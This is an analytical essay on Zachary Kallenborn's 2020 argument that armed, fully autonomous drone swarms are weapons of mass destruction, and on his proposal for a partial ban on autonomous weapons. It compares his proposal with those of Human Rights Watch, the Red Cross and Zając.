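# Zachary Kallenborn's proposal for a partial ban on autonomous weapons

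## Up to May 2020: why Kallenborn classed some drone swarms as weapons of mass destruction

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human decision. A remotely piloted drone is not one. Limited forms have existed for decades, for instance in sea mines and anti-aircraft systems. The controversy is mostly about newer weapons that could move around and choose people as targets.

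Since 2013, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots has called for a comprehensive ban, meaning a treaty against all weapons that select and attack targets without "meaningful human control". People still disagree about how much a person must decide about an attack for control to be meaningful. By November 2018, the campaign had 87 member organisations in 49 countries (Wareham, 2018, *Statement on the Way Forward*).

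States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus, so a single objector can stop an agreement. In November 2018 they agreed to keep talking, but Human Rights Watch (2019) complained that they had no clear objective or timetable for a treaty. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Country Views on Killer Robots* (2018) lists 28 states that backed a full ban that month and about a dozen, including the United States and Russia, that opposed negotiating any treaty. China was among the 28, but wanted to ban only use, not development or production.

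The campaign's best-known image comes from *Slaughterbots*, a film in which swarms of tiny drones recognise people and kill them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made it with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, and showed it at the CCW in November 2017. Russell (2022) explains in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that he wanted to persuade governments that such weapons would become cheap weapons of mass destruction (WMD) and so threaten governments' own security.

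In May 2020, the US Air Force's Center for Strategic Deterrence Studies published the study *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* by Zachary Kallenborn, an American consultant on unmanned systems and WMD terrorism. Five months later, he proposed in *Foreign Policy* that states ban only the most dangerous autonomous weapons.

### Swarms, drones en masse and AFADS

Kallenborn defines a drone swarm as a set of unmanned platforms or weapons that pursue a shared objective and adjust their behaviour by communicating with one another. "Drone" here includes vehicles on land, at sea and in space. The members of a swarm may be miles apart and have different jobs. They count as one swarm because they exchange information, which lets the group rearrange itself when it loses a member, for example.

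Kallenborn uses the term "drones en masse" for many drones that do not communicate with each other but whose actions one or more people coordinate, either live or by programming them beforehand. From a distance, they can look the same as a swarm. At the 2018 Winter Olympics, a thousand drones formed moving pictures in the sky. Kallenborn uses the show to illustrate what swarms might do, but he adds in a note that those drones were not a true swarm because they followed a program and did not communicate.

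Human attention limits the size of any group of drones, but it limits drones en masse more than swarms, because a swarm handles part of the coordination itself. A swarm also gives defenders an extra target, the messages between its members. Swarms are much harder to develop, too. A militant group can buy ordinary drones and launch them together, but getting them to communicate and adapt is a serious technical problem.

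Kallenborn states that armed, fully autonomous drone swarms (AFADS) are weapons of mass destruction (WMD), but that drone swarms in general are not. Many swarms carry no weapons, and in an armed swarm people can still approve each shot. "Fully autonomous" means that the swarm both moves and chooses its targets by itself. He also accepts that any other autonomous weapon capable of mass casualties could qualify as a WMD.

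### The trouble with existing definitions

No single definition settles whether something is a weapon of mass destruction (WMD). Seth Carus, a scholar of the term, found 20 different definitions in use in the US government alone. Kallenborn sorts them into two classes. Some define WMD by type, as nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, often adding radiological weapons and sometimes high explosives. Others define them by effect, as weapons that destroy or kill on a massive scale. A few combine the two.

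Lists of weapons are easy to apply, but they don't explain why each weapon is included, so they don't help classify a weapon that nobody anticipated when drawing them up. Definitions based on effects are too broad, because they would include very large conventional bombs, the airliners used on 11 September 2001 and perhaps a chemical plant that terrorists might attack.

Carus preferred the UN's definition, which covers atomic, radioactive, chemical and biological weapons, and future weapons with "characteristics comparable in destructive effect". (Kallenborn's study dates the definition to 1946. *A Weapons of Mass Destruction Strategy for the 21st Century*, which Mauroni, Kallenborn, Carus and colleagues published in 2021, dates it to 1948.) Kallenborn objects that chemical and biological weapons vary too much in destructive effect to serve as a measure. An assassin killed the Bulgarian dissident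 Georgi Markov with a single pellet of the toxin ricin, and if a weapon only had to be that destructive to qualify, handguns would be WMD.

This reading is rather uncharitable, since the definition can equally refer to what such weapons can do at scale. Kallenborn reads it that way himself later in the study, when he discusses tiny swarms. He concedes that a swarm with one lightly armed drone could not kill many people, but argues that this does not affect the category, because almost any traditional WMD can also be trivially small.

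Kallenborn asks why officials and scholars separate WMD from other weapons, rather than proposing his own definition. He finds three reasons: the degree of harm, morality and the method of action. He then checks swarms against each.

### Degree of harm

Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons can easily cause mass casualties. Chemical weapons caused more than 1.3 million casualties in the First World War, including about 90,000 deaths. Kallenborn argues that drone swarms belong with these weapons because a large enough swarm would exceed any number of deaths chosen as the threshold for "mass". His example is a swarm of 10,000 heavily armed drones, which would meet virtually any threshold. In his view, the main limit on a swarm's size is the software that coordinates the drones, which many laboratories, companies and armed forces were working on.

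An obvious objection is that 10,000 of almost any weapon, including manned bombers, would also qualify as weapons of mass destruction. Kallenborn therefore has to explain why swarms can grow so large when other forces cannot. In his summary of the study for the Modern War Institute at West Point, he argues that drones are easy to acquire and that turning them into a swarm takes only suitable hardware, software and money. Russell, in his version of the argument, adds that because no one has to supervise each weapon, the number of weapons no longer depends on the number of people available to operate them.

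That is a real difference from bombers, but the 10,000-drone example overstates it, because the cheap drones are small. Kallenborn acknowledges that production costs will probably rise as swarms become more sophisticated and carry more over longer distances, which may cancel some of their advantage. He also says they are less lethal than traditional WMD. *In Defense of 'WMD'* (2020), an article he published two months after the study, ranks them alongside chemical weapons, some biological weapons and potentially low-yield nuclear weapons, and well below a bomb that destroys a city.

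The evidence that swarms could easily be scaled up was also weaker than it looked. In the West Point article, Kallenborn cites the chip maker Intel, which flew 100 drones at once in 2016, 300 in 2017 and 2,018 in 2018. But drones can fly together without communicating, as he acknowledges in his note on the Olympics, so these figures alone don't show that true swarms were growing at that rate. In January 2017, the US Defense Department announced a test of 103 unarmed microdrones that did make collective decisions.

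Kallenborn found no case of anyone using a true swarm against soldiers or civilians, so there was no actual harm to measure. The closest case was a January 2018 attack on two Russian bases in Syria with 13 crude drones, which were drones en masse rather than a true swarm. Russia said that it had stopped them all and that no one was hurt. The Free Alawite Movement, which claimed responsibility, said that it had destroyed an S-400 air-defence launcher, but Kallenborn could not confirm this. His West Point article mentions ten drones and one base, probably because it covers only the attack on the Hmeimim air base. The Jordan Times' *Drone attack on Russian bases in Syria; no casualties* (2018) reports that Russia's defence ministry counted ten drones there and three more at the naval base in Tartus.

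The finding on harm was a forecast, made in 2020, of what these swarms could do in principle. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) still describes swarming as "not yet a fully mature class of technology".

### Morality

The laws of war require an attacker to take feasible precautions to spare civilians. Kallenborn argues that this is nearly impossible with WMD. Wind carries chemical and biological agents beyond their targets, and a nuclear blast is too big to confine to military targets. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima killed about 20,000 soldiers and at least 70,000 civilians.

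A swarm whose human operators choose the targets does not have this problem, and Kallenborn sees no moral difference between it and any other long-range weapon. In AFADS, however, software chooses the targets. It must tell a rifle from a rake, perhaps in rain or shadow, and then judge whether the person is a lawful target. A man with a rifle may be a farmer, guerrillas often wear nothing that marks them as fighters, and a sick or wounded soldier may no longer be a lawful target. Kallenborn cites the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who in 2012 expected machines to achieve no more than limited discrimination, in narrowly constrained circumstances, within the next 50 years.

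Another roboticist, Ronald Arkin, had argued that machines might eventually do better than people. Kallenborn lists six of his reasons:

- A robot is expendable and can afford to hold its fire.
- Its sensors may be better than human senses.
- It has no emotions to cloud its judgement.
- It is less prone to confirmation bias.
- It can combine more sources of information, faster.
- In a mixed team, it could report the crimes of its human comrades.

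Kallenborn answers four of Arkin's arguments. He argues that freedom from emotion and bias helps only once a machine has near-human judgement, which he did not expect soon. He doubts that armies would let robots hold back much more than soldiers do, because robots are expendable but still valuable. He considers the reporting of crimes irrelevant when robots fight alone. His only response on better sensors and faster use of information is a general remark that several of Arkin's arguments need technology that did not yet exist. He concedes that Arkin makes a compelling case that future technology may reduce the problem.

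The risk depends on where commanders place a weapon as well as on its software. South Korea's SGR-A1 gun turret can select targets, but it stands in the demilitarised zone on the North Korean border, where there are hardly any civilians, and it cannot move. Kallenborn imagines a self-targeting turret on the Antarctic ice, which would threaten almost no one unless it were given wheels and could reach a research station. This is why his definition of AFADS includes self-movement. He grants that the risk also varies with the setting. Warships on the open sea are easier to recognise than fighters in a town, and a swarm that attacked only other drones might harm nobody.

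Most of this applies to any mobile autonomous weapon that targets people, including a single drone. The risk specific to swarms, according to *In Defense of 'WMD'*, is that if one drone mistakes civilian vehicles for military transports, it can pass the mistake on to all the others. Viveros Álvarez (2024) makes a later legal argument for the same classification in *Drone Swarms as Weapons of Mass Destruction*. She argues that no operator can meaningfully control a swarm of thousands, and concludes that large swarms are inherently indiscriminate, though she doesn't classify small ones as weapons of mass destruction.

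Russell thinks this whole line of argument is a mistake. He worries that the weapons would be selective, so that someone could order a swarm to kill all the men of fighting age in a city, or every member of an ethnic group. Kallenborn also sees that danger and writes that AFADS might attract genocidal states, because ethnic markers are often visible. The two positions are compatible, since software may be able to sort people by appearance long before it can judge who is a lawful target. But better software would weaken Kallenborn's moral objection and strengthen Russell's.

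### Method of action, and whether two out of three is enough

The remaining reason for treating WMD separately is that they work through disease, poisoning or radiation, which can go on harming people long after the attack and which require special defences such as vaccines, protective suits and detectors. Swarms deliver ordinary weapons, and Kallenborn says explicitly that they do not meet this criterion. If a swarm carried a chemical agent, the agent would be the WMD, as it would be on any other vehicle.

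AFADS therefore resemble WMD in two of the three respects. Kallenborn doesn't say how many a weapon needs to count as WMD. It can't need all three, because many official definitions include radiological weapons, which he says do not easily cause mass casualties. It is less clear whether two are enough. Air forces can kill on an enormous scale, and did so indiscriminately in Dresden and Tokyo, but hardly anyone calls bombers WMD. Kallenborn, following the philosopher C. A. J. Coady, answers that conventional bombing need not be indiscriminate, whereas WMD seem inherently indiscriminate.

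The classification then depends on the word "inherent", which is its weakest point. Nerve gas drifts because it is a gas, whereas AFADS fail to spare civilians because of the limits of computer vision and the places where someone might send them, both of which can change. Kallenborn partly admits this in the study, where he says that AFADS could be grouped with WMD on moral grounds "until then", meaning until the technology improves. In the West Point article he goes further and doubts that reliable discrimination will be possible in the near future, "if ever". The study's version is easier to defend. It supports treating large AFADS like WMD for now, as a matter of policy, and leaves open whether they are the same kind of weapon.

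Kallenborn himself was later more tentative. In July 2020 he described AFADS as "plausibly" WMD. In a 2021 strategy article, he, Mauroni, Carus and Ron Fizer called for debate on which emerging weapons, "if any", belong in the category, though they said their own precise answers differed.

### Would states build them, and what for?

None of this would matter much if states were never going to hand over the decision to fire. Kallenborn finds the incentives mixed.

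The pressure to make swarms autonomous comes mainly from the number of drones. Each function that the software takes over leaves the operator less to watch, and with tens of thousands of drones, assigning a person to every armed one is infeasible. Drone crews were already under strain. In a 2017 RAND Corporation study, about a third of the US Air Force operators in the focus groups showed signs of burnout. Operators are also a weak point in battle, since killing one could disable the swarm, and waiting for their approval gives the enemy time to shoot first or move. The harm argument is therefore tied to the moral one, because people will struggle to control a swarm big enough to kill on a massive scale.

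But states may fear losing control of a swarm. A faulty one could kill its own side's troops or civilians, or stray across a border and bring another country into the war. Errors in complicated software are hard to find, and an enemy might plant some. Public opinion at home and abroad could also hold governments back, and Kallenborn cites the 28 states that wanted a ban. The culture of an air force built around pilots may have the same effect. He reads the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons as effectively ruling AFADS out, but notes that it is not law and that its standard of "appropriate human judgment" is vague. He concludes that it is "plausible" that some state will decide that the benefits outweigh the risks.

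He then considers how well such a state could use a swarm in the traditional roles of WMD. His most important conclusion for arms control is that swarms would be good at killing large numbers of unprotected people but poor strategic deterrents. A deterrent has to be reliable, because an enemy who expects to stop an attack will not be frightened by the threat of it, and there are many defences against drones. Researchers at Bard College had counted 537 counter-drone products on the market by December 2019, and jamming, nets and ordinary anti-aircraft weapons may also work. Kallenborn cautions that nobody yet knew how well these defences would work against a real swarm. Civilians would have almost none of them.

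Kallenborn thinks a single drone is usually better for assassination, since a swarm is noisy and conspicuous. Swarms might help to keep an enemy out of an area, if their batteries last. Infantry spread over open ground would also be vulnerable to them. Armies therefore have uses for swarms other than massacre, which makes swarms harder to give up.

### What the label would change in law

Classifying AFADS as WMD would have narrow direct legal effects. The Seabed Treaty bars states from placing "nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction" on the ocean floor, and the Outer Space Treaty has a similar rule for space. Neither treaty defines weapons of mass destruction. Kallenborn argues that if AFADS are WMD, both treaties already cover them without new negotiations. His study has no legal force, and his first recommendation is that the United States and other governments formally declare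 that AFADS fall under these treaties. Even then, the rules would apply only on the seabed and in space, not in the towns where a swarm could kill the most people.

UN Security Council Resolution 1540 obliges states to keep WMD out of the hands of terrorists and other non-state groups, which is closer to the danger Kallenborn describes. But its text deals specifically with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, so calling swarms WMD would not extend it to them. Kallenborn suggests updating the resolution to cover ready-made AFADS and the software that lets drones cooperate and pick targets.

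Kallenborn expects the WMD label to affect political decisions too, especially decisions about going to war. In a *Washington Post* poll of December 2012, 17 percent of Americans wanted their military involved in Syria, and 63 percent did if the Syrian government used chemical weapons on its people. But the question named chemical weapons, which have had a bad reputation for a century, so the poll is not evidence that people would react the same way to a drone attack because officials called it a WMD attack.

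The study is less specific about treaties than the proposal that followed it. Kallenborn notes that a ban on all autonomous weapons would include AFADS, and he lists treaties against fully autonomous weapons among the ways to stop AFADS from emerging. He also suggests a "swarm score" for deciding when a swarm is dangerous enough to count, and research into how inspectors could verify that a swarm is not autonomous. He expects any ban's success to depend on how much military value states see in the weapons.

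## October 2020: the proposal to ban only the most dangerous autonomous weapons

*Foreign Policy* published Kallenborn's article "A Partial Ban on Autonomous Weapons Would Make Everyone Safer" on 14 October 2020. The Geneva talks were then heading for a review conference in December 2021, which many people regarded as the deadline for action, according to Human Rights Watch (2021). Campaigners were asking for a broader ban than Kallenborn was. Six days after his article, *Shared Concerns, Desire for Human Control Should Spur Regulation* (2020), by Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic, called a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons "essential and achievable".

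The title gives Kallenborn's conclusion. His May 2020 study and two later articles supply the reasoning and the list of weapons. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, published *Applying arms-control frameworks to autonomous weapons* in 2021. The other article, *Is It Too Late to Stop the Spread of Autonomous Weapons?*, appeared in the magazine *The National Interest* after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Put together, the argument is:

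1. Autonomous weapons differ greatly in how dangerous they are.
2. The major military powers will not give up all of them.
3. The worst dangers come from a few types.
4. States would lose little by renouncing those types. (Reconstruction.)
5. Therefore, a narrow ban would bring most of the safety of a comprehensive one, at a price that states might pay. (Partly a reconstruction.)

Kallenborn says that some autonomous weapons are more dangerous than others and that the great powers resist a general ban. He names the weapons he fears most but doesn't estimate their share of the total danger, so the phrase "most of the safety" goes beyond what he wrote. He only implies that states would lose little from a partial ban, and his evidence supports this claim less than the others.

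### Sorting weapons by risk

In the Brookings article, Kallenborn suggests sorting autonomous weapons into tiers, based mainly on how likely a weapon is to make a mistake and how much danger a mistake would pose to civilians.

The likelihood of a mistake depends on what the weapon senses, how it processes the signal and what it then decides. A landmine senses pressure, and its sensitivity determines whether a child can set it off or only a tank can. Some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target, home in on radar signals. Weapons that recognise targets through machine learning are less predictable, because fog, tree branches or an unusual colour can mislead them. Kallenborn mentions an advanced vision system that mistook an apple for an iPod because of a sticky note.

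Kallenborn puts defensive turrets that shoot down incoming missiles at sea in the lowest tier. One example is the US Phalanx gun, which stays on its ship and usually fires with few civilians nearby.

A large swarm that searches a city for people to kill, by contrast, has to recognise its targets by sight among crowds and buildings, and it can move on to places its commanders never intended. Its size also multiplies the damage. Kallenborn asks readers to imagine 1,000 of the drones from *Slaughterbots* loose in a city, and adds that India wants a swarm of 1,000 drones that works without human control. He places offensive weapons that use machine learning to target people in a higher tier than the ship's gun. At the top he puts autonomous chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which he thinks nobody should ever use.

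These tiers mostly measure the risk of accidents, so they miss the deliberate massacres that worry Russell. A better system would also consider how much harm someone could do with the weapon on purpose. The ship's gun would still rank low, but a swarm that hunts people would not move to a safer tier just because its software made fewer mistakes.

It is also not obvious that a few types of weapon account for most of the danger. In his Modern War Institute article, Kallenborn asks why autonomous drones wouldn't spread to unstable regions as the AK-47 did. Rifles have killed enormous numbers of people because so many fighters have them, even though no single rifle is a weapon of mass destruction. If small autonomous weapons spread in the same way, a ban on the largest swarms would fail to prevent much of the harm.

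### Where the ban would stop

Kallenborn takes two existing treaties as models. The Ottawa Convention bans anti-personnel mines but not anti-vehicle mines, which need much more pressure to explode. He suggests that a treaty on autonomous weapons might likewise cover only anti-personnel weapons that use machine learning. The Chemical Weapons Convention divides chemicals into three schedules, according to their past use as weapons and their civilian uses, and restricts each schedule differently. This second comparison is loose, because the convention bans all chemical weapons and uses the schedules to set rules for declaring, inspecting and trading particular chemicals.

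In *The National Interest*, Kallenborn recommends that the United States consider binding limits on its own development of certain weapons, particularly autonomous nuclear weapons and "massive anti-personnel drone swarms". A treaty on the Ottawa model would ban much more, including even a single drone that uses machine learning to hunt soldiers. Kallenborn opposes broad bans, especially on defensive systems and on low-risk weapons such as radar-seeking loitering munitions.

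Kallenborn also measures risk differently in the two articles. In the Brookings article, he is mainly concerned with risk to civilians. In *The National Interest*, he advises the United States on how to control the spread of these weapons and tells it to consider a weapon's military value, its effect on regional and global competition, and how easily others could acquire it.

His main example there is the F-AI, an imaginary American fighter jet of 2050 that flies and fights almost entirely by itself. Such a jet might pose little danger to civilians, but a rival that obtained it could upset the balance of power. Kallenborn proposes protecting its software from theft and watching for trafficking and foreign copies, rather than banning the jet. In some cases he wants the United States to help autonomous weapons spread, for example by giving more reliable systems to countries that would otherwise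 field untested ones.

Kallenborn also overstates how much he disagrees with the campaigners. He writes at Brookings that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wants to ban all autonomous weapons. But the campaign's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Policy Brief* (2020), published a month after his *Foreign Policy* article, calls for prohibiting "certain" autonomous weapons, including those that use sensors to identify people and automatically apply force to them, and for meaningful human control over the rest. This is still comprehensive in that no weapon could attack without such control, but it would allow a ship's gun supervised by its crew.

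The disagreement is therefore about weapons between the two extremes. The campaign would ban a single drone that selects and kills people. Kallenborn's Ottawa-style treaty would probably ban it too, but his shorter list would not.

### Why he expects a comprehensive ban to fail

Some autonomous weapons already do jobs for which people are too slow. A person typically takes 250 milliseconds to react to something they see. According to Kallenborn, a defensive system made by the German company Rheinmetall can react to an incoming rocket-propelled grenade in less than one millisecond. He writes in a Brookings article that giving up such weapons in a treaty would be "foolish". He is presenting the military's case in that passage, but in *The National Interest* he gives his own view that the United States is right to oppose broad bans.

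Besides saving operators, autonomy lets a drone keep working when the enemy jams its radio link. Governments also fear that a rival will build the weapons they have given up.

It would be hard to persuade military powers to accept a blanket ban that covered defensive weapons like the ship's gun. Fast automatic weapons are one of the defences against large swarms, and Kallenborn reports that the general in charge of modernising the US Army thought such speed might be necessary to stop them. If a treaty banned both the gun and the swarm, a navy that obeyed it would be more exposed to an enemy that cheated. Kallenborn argues that a more precise treaty would let military powers separate the weapons they are afraid to give up from those that arms-control advocates fear will spread. He thinks this might make military powers more willing to agree.

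In *The National Interest*, Kallenborn argues that the United States should consider supporting formal treaty talks, but only if a complete ban is ruled out first. He recommends the approach of the International Committee of the Red Cross, which emphasises how predictable a weapon is and what it targets. The United States would gain a way to limit weapons that threaten it, but supporters of a full ban would have to give up their main demand before the talks began, with no guarantee of a narrower ban in return.

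It is also unclear how much the powers' resistance depended on the ban's scope. Russell writes in *Issues in Science and Technology* that the United States and Russia together prevented any discussion of a legally binding instrument, and in 2021 the United States called for a non-binding code of conduct instead. A partial ban would still be binding, so it would address only part of their objection.

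### What armies would lose

Kallenborn proposes at Brookings starting discussions with weapons that pose a high risk to civilians and have low military value. This approach works well for the ship's gun, which states would keep because it is low-risk and valuable. It doesn't settle what to do about the large anti-personnel swarm, which is dangerous but may be very useful.

Kallenborn's own study offers the best evidence that large drone swarms would be useful to armies, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that armies would lose little from a ban. He calls infantry units "ideal targets", partly because they seldom have much air defence of their own. A swarm of cheap drones large enough to devastate a town could also destroy a battalion. In *The National Interest*, he attributes the military value of AI-enabled autonomous weapons to mass and speed, and mentions that India had demonstrated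 a 75-drone swarm capable of striking soldiers and vehicles autonomously.

States would give up less military capability if the ban covered only swarms that target people. They would lose the use of swarms against infantry, but navies could keep them for attacking ships. The study describes a model of an attack on an American destroyer in which eight drones were enough to overwhelm the ship's defences and would probably hit it four times, though jamming could considerably reduce the number of hits. The model involved drones en masse rather than a swarm, but it suggests why a navy might want a swarm.

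Armies could also keep their swarms and give up only full autonomy. Requiring human approval might be a small burden for a small swarm, but operators could not keep up with a very large one, and hiring more of them would cancel the savings. An army that accepted this limit would lose some of the mass and speed that made the swarm attractive.

Unreliability is a better reason to expect states to agree to a ban. Kallenborn notes that the United States gave up chemical weapons partly because they were too unreliable, and a swarm that wastes munitions or endangers its own side is not very useful either. This reason gets weaker as the technology improves, so a ban might be easier to agree on before armies have swarms that work.

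It also won't persuade every government. Bashar al-Assad's government used chemical weapons extensively in Syria, and Kallenborn writes that for a regime suppressing its own people, "some unreliability may be more feature than bug". Governments that are likely to use swarms against civilians may therefore be especially unwilling to give them up.

A state might still accept a ban on a useful weapon if its enemies gave the weapon up too. Kallenborn calls massive swarms a potential "asymmetric threat" to the United States, meaning that a weaker opponent could use them to offset American strength. A ban could therefore make the United States safer, because it could gain more from other countries giving up swarms than it lost by giving up its own. This is a stronger argument for a ban than the claim that swarms have little military value.

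But weaker states have the opposite incentive. Kallenborn cautiously suggests that cheap autonomous weapons probably favour the defender, so a small country with a powerful neighbour might not want to give them up. The argument also depends on states being able to trust one another to comply.

### Autonomous nuclear weapons

The 2020 study is about swarms and doesn't propose a separate ban on autonomous nuclear weapons. In the later articles, these weapons are among Kallenborn's clearest candidates for restriction. He writes in *The National Interest* that they create potentially catastrophic risks for the United States itself. They also fit his test of high risk and low military value better than swarms do, because a state can have a nuclear deterrent without letting software decide when to use it. A government that feared losing its leaders in a surprise attack might disagree that their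 military value is low.

Some governments have already moved in this direction. In Foreign Affairs' *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare* (2024), Paul Scharre, an expert on autonomous weapons at the Center for a New American Security, reports that the United States declared in 2022 that it would always keep a human "in the loop" for decisions to use nuclear weapons. Britain adopted a similar policy that year, but Russia and China had not done so when he wrote. Scharre calls human control over nuclear weapons an easy starting point for international agreement. The American and British commitments were national policies, which a later government could change more easily than a treaty.

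Militaries showed much less sign of restraint about other weapons. According to *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024), they seemed to be considering anything less dangerous than autonomous nuclear weapons, partly because jamming and underwater warfare favour weapons that need no human operator. A treaty limited to autonomous nuclear weapons might therefore be the easiest partial ban to agree, but it would not cover the conventionally armed swarms that Kallenborn's study was about.

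## Objections since 2020: where to draw the line and how to check it

Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to Kallenborn's *Foreign Policy* article. Most objections to a ban like his come from people writing about autonomous weapons in general, and he discussed some of the difficulties in other work.

The paper that most closely resembles Kallenborn's work came out in the same month as his article. In *Licence to Kill*, written for Germany's Friedrich Naumann Foundation, Reitmeier (2020) urged governments to classify fully autonomous drone swarms as weapons of mass destruction. She gives the same two reasons as Kallenborn, scale and indiscriminate harm, and mentions the same two treaties. Her endnotes don't name him, and her points match his May study rather than the article. She also wants a global ban on all lethal autonomous weapons, the kind of treaty Kallenborn thinks will fail.

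Canadian campaigners also used his later writing to argue for a broad ban. Ceasefire.ca's *Swarming military drones bring new urgency to push for killer robot ban* (2021) quotes his argument that swarms are weapons of mass destruction and notes that he thinks a broad ban may be unattainable, but still calls on Canada to champion one. Calling swarms weapons of mass destruction can therefore support either a partial or a broad ban, since the horror of one weapon is no reason to permit the others.

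### What a narrow ban would permit

A treaty that lists forbidden weapons does not restrict any others. Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020), also published that October, proposes a treaty meant to avoid this. It would cover every weapon that selects and attacks targets by processing sensor data, and it begins with a general duty to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force. The duty would bind police forces as well as armies, and because it concerns what people do rather than particular machines, it would also apply to weapons that nobody foresaw during the negotiations.

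The treaty would then ban outright any weapon that by its nature works without meaningful human control, for example because its machine learning makes its effects unpredictable or impossible to explain. It would also ban any weapon that picks out people by data such as weight, heat or sound. States could keep other autonomous weapons if they met specific requirements for human control.

Human Rights Watch and Kallenborn both use the landmine treaty as a model. Kallenborn stresses that it exempts anti-vehicle mines, while Human Rights Watch points out that it bans mines that the victim sets off but not those that a soldier detonates by remote control. Both descriptions are correct, so the precedent doesn't settle whether a new treaty should restrict weapons by what they target or by whether a human controls them.

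Frank Sauer, in *Stepping back from the brink*, accepts that a duty of human control and a ban on autonomous weapons may be two sides of the same coin, but argues that they are still different approaches. A ban requires states to decide which machines are forbidden, while a duty requires them to decide whether a person exercised enough control in each attack, which may be just as hard. Brian Cox, a retired US Army lawyer, raises the problem of classifying machines in the Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive*, written after the Geneva meeting of December 2021. His example is a gun that shoots down rockets and mortar shells and can be set to wait for approval, fire under supervision or fire alone. Cox argues that even when it fires alone, the engineers who programmed it have made the targeting decision. That is plausible for a gun that shoots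 at rockets, but much less so for a drone in a town, because the engineers could not know who would be there.

The best defence of a narrow ban is that the alternative may be no ban at all. Zając, a philosopher at the Polish Academy of Sciences, makes this case in *Beyond Deadlock* (2022). He proposes several limited measures and argues that it is immoral to delay them in the hope of a broader ban. In his view, an unregulated arms race would do far more damage than autonomous weapons that only attacked tanks and ships. A narrow treaty also wouldn't stop willing states from going further. By his count, 13 of Latin America's 20 states had endorsed a full ban, and he suggests that they could conclude a regional one, as African states have done for nuclear weapons.

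This is a good argument if the military powers would sign the narrow treaty. If they wouldn't, campaigners would have lowered their demands for nothing. Zając expects limits on firepower to win universal acceptance unless indiscriminate swarms come to offer a decisive military advantage, and those swarms are the weapon Kallenborn most wants to ban. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* (2026) warns that talk of "ban or bust" may hide both how much states already agree on and how many separate disagreements they have.

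Kallenborn could also answer much of the objection by changing his proposal. A treaty could use the tiers from his Brookings article to ban the most dangerous weapons, and require human supervision of the rest or limit where armies use them. He doesn't say what the restrictions on the lower tiers would be, and without such restrictions the loophole remains.

### Whether harm is the right test

Some critics think Kallenborn is wrong to draw the line by swarm size. Human Rights Watch argues that a machine that kills people because they match a data profile violates their dignity, and that the profile may discriminate by age, sex or race. On this view, a drone that kills one person this way is already unacceptable, and a larger swarm does the same wrong to more people.

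The International Committee of the Red Cross reached a similar list on more practical grounds. In 2021 it recommended that states ban autonomous weapons whose effects are unpredictable and those that target people. It also recommended restricting the rest, for instance by limiting what they may attack, for how long and over how large an area.

Zając uses several tests to decide what to restrict. He would ban autonomous weapons with nuclear or comparable warheads and cap the firepower of the others to limit how much damage a malfunction can do. He proposes a moratorium on targeting people because a machine may fail to detect that a soldier in uniform is surrendering or wounded, whereas a tank usually remains a lawful target even after its crew gives up. He also wants to suspend production of very small autonomous weapons, which terrorists could smuggle, and of weapons that change their own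 algorithms during combat, whose new behaviour nobody would have tested. He prefers renewable moratoria for most of these because nobody knows whether better software will solve the problems.

The proposals would treat four kinds of weapon roughly as follows:

| Weapon | Kallenborn's short list | Human Rights Watch | Red Cross | Zając |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun that shoots down missiles | Allows | Allows with human control | Allows with restrictions | Allows |
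| One drone that selects and kills people | Allows | Bans | Bans | Suspends |
| Large swarm that selects and kills people | Bans | Bans | Bans | Suspends |
| Large swarm that attacks only tanks | Allows | Allows with human control | Allows with restrictions, if predictable | Allows up to a limit on firepower |

All four would ban large swarms that hunt people. Kallenborn's short list differs mainly in allowing single drones, so its emphasis on mass harm narrows the ban without covering any such swarms that the others would allow.

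The harm a weapon could cause matters even if it doesn't aim at people. In his 2020 study, Kallenborn describes drones that search a chemical plant for storage tanks and break them open, releasing gas over a town. Software that recognised only storage tanks would pass a test based on whether a weapon targets people, though the laws of war and the Red Cross's restrictions would still apply. Autonomous nuclear weapons are an even clearer case, because their danger comes from how many people they could kill.

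An argument based on harm may also persuade governments that don't care much about dignity. Scharre, who doubts that a wholesale ban is realistic, warns in Foreign Affairs that a state could send masses of autonomous weapons to kill thousands of people at a time. That threatens national security in a way a single drone does not. The most sensible treaty would probably use both tests, banning the targeting of people and separately limiting destructive power.

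### How large a swarm is too large

A limit on destructive power requires a way to measure swarms, or at least to compare them. In his study, Kallenborn suggests a "swarm score" that combines the number of armed drones with the type and size of their munitions. He points to the firepower scores used in war games, which combine a weapon's lethality with its rate of fire. The enemy's defences affect how many people die, but the swarm score would ignore them so that states could compare swarms on the same basis.

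He gives no formula. Suppose, with invented numbers, that states assigned one point to a drone with a grenade-sized charge and five points to a drone with a larger bomb, and banned any autonomous swarm that scored more than 1,000. A swarm with 1,000 small charges and 200 larger bombs would score

1,000 × 1 + 200 × 5 = 2,000

which is twice the limit. But its owner could declare it as four swarms, each with 250 small charges and 50 larger bombs:

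250 × 1 + 50 × 5 = 500

Each of the four would score half the limit, so all would be legal. Together they could attack the same town at the same hour with the same weapons as the forbidden swarm.

Kallenborn's definition of a swarm partly deals with this trick. If the four groups communicated, they would count as one swarm and the declaration would be false. But the owner could program the groups to attack on a timetable without exchanging messages, which would make them four separate swarms. Or the owner could enable communication between the groups with a software update just before a war. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2021) concedes that a true swarm can be hard to tell from many drones that take their orders from a single application.

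States could instead limit how many armed drones each of them owns. That would stop them from evading the ban by dividing a swarm, but it would also limit remotely piloted drones, which Kallenborn doesn't want to ban, and Russia and Ukraine have both fielded more than a million drones. States could also drop the score and ban every mobile weapon that uses machine learning to target people, whether it flies alone or in a swarm. Dividing a swarm would then achieve nothing. This is the better solution, but it would broaden Kallenborn's narrow ban until it was close to the one the Red Cross proposes.

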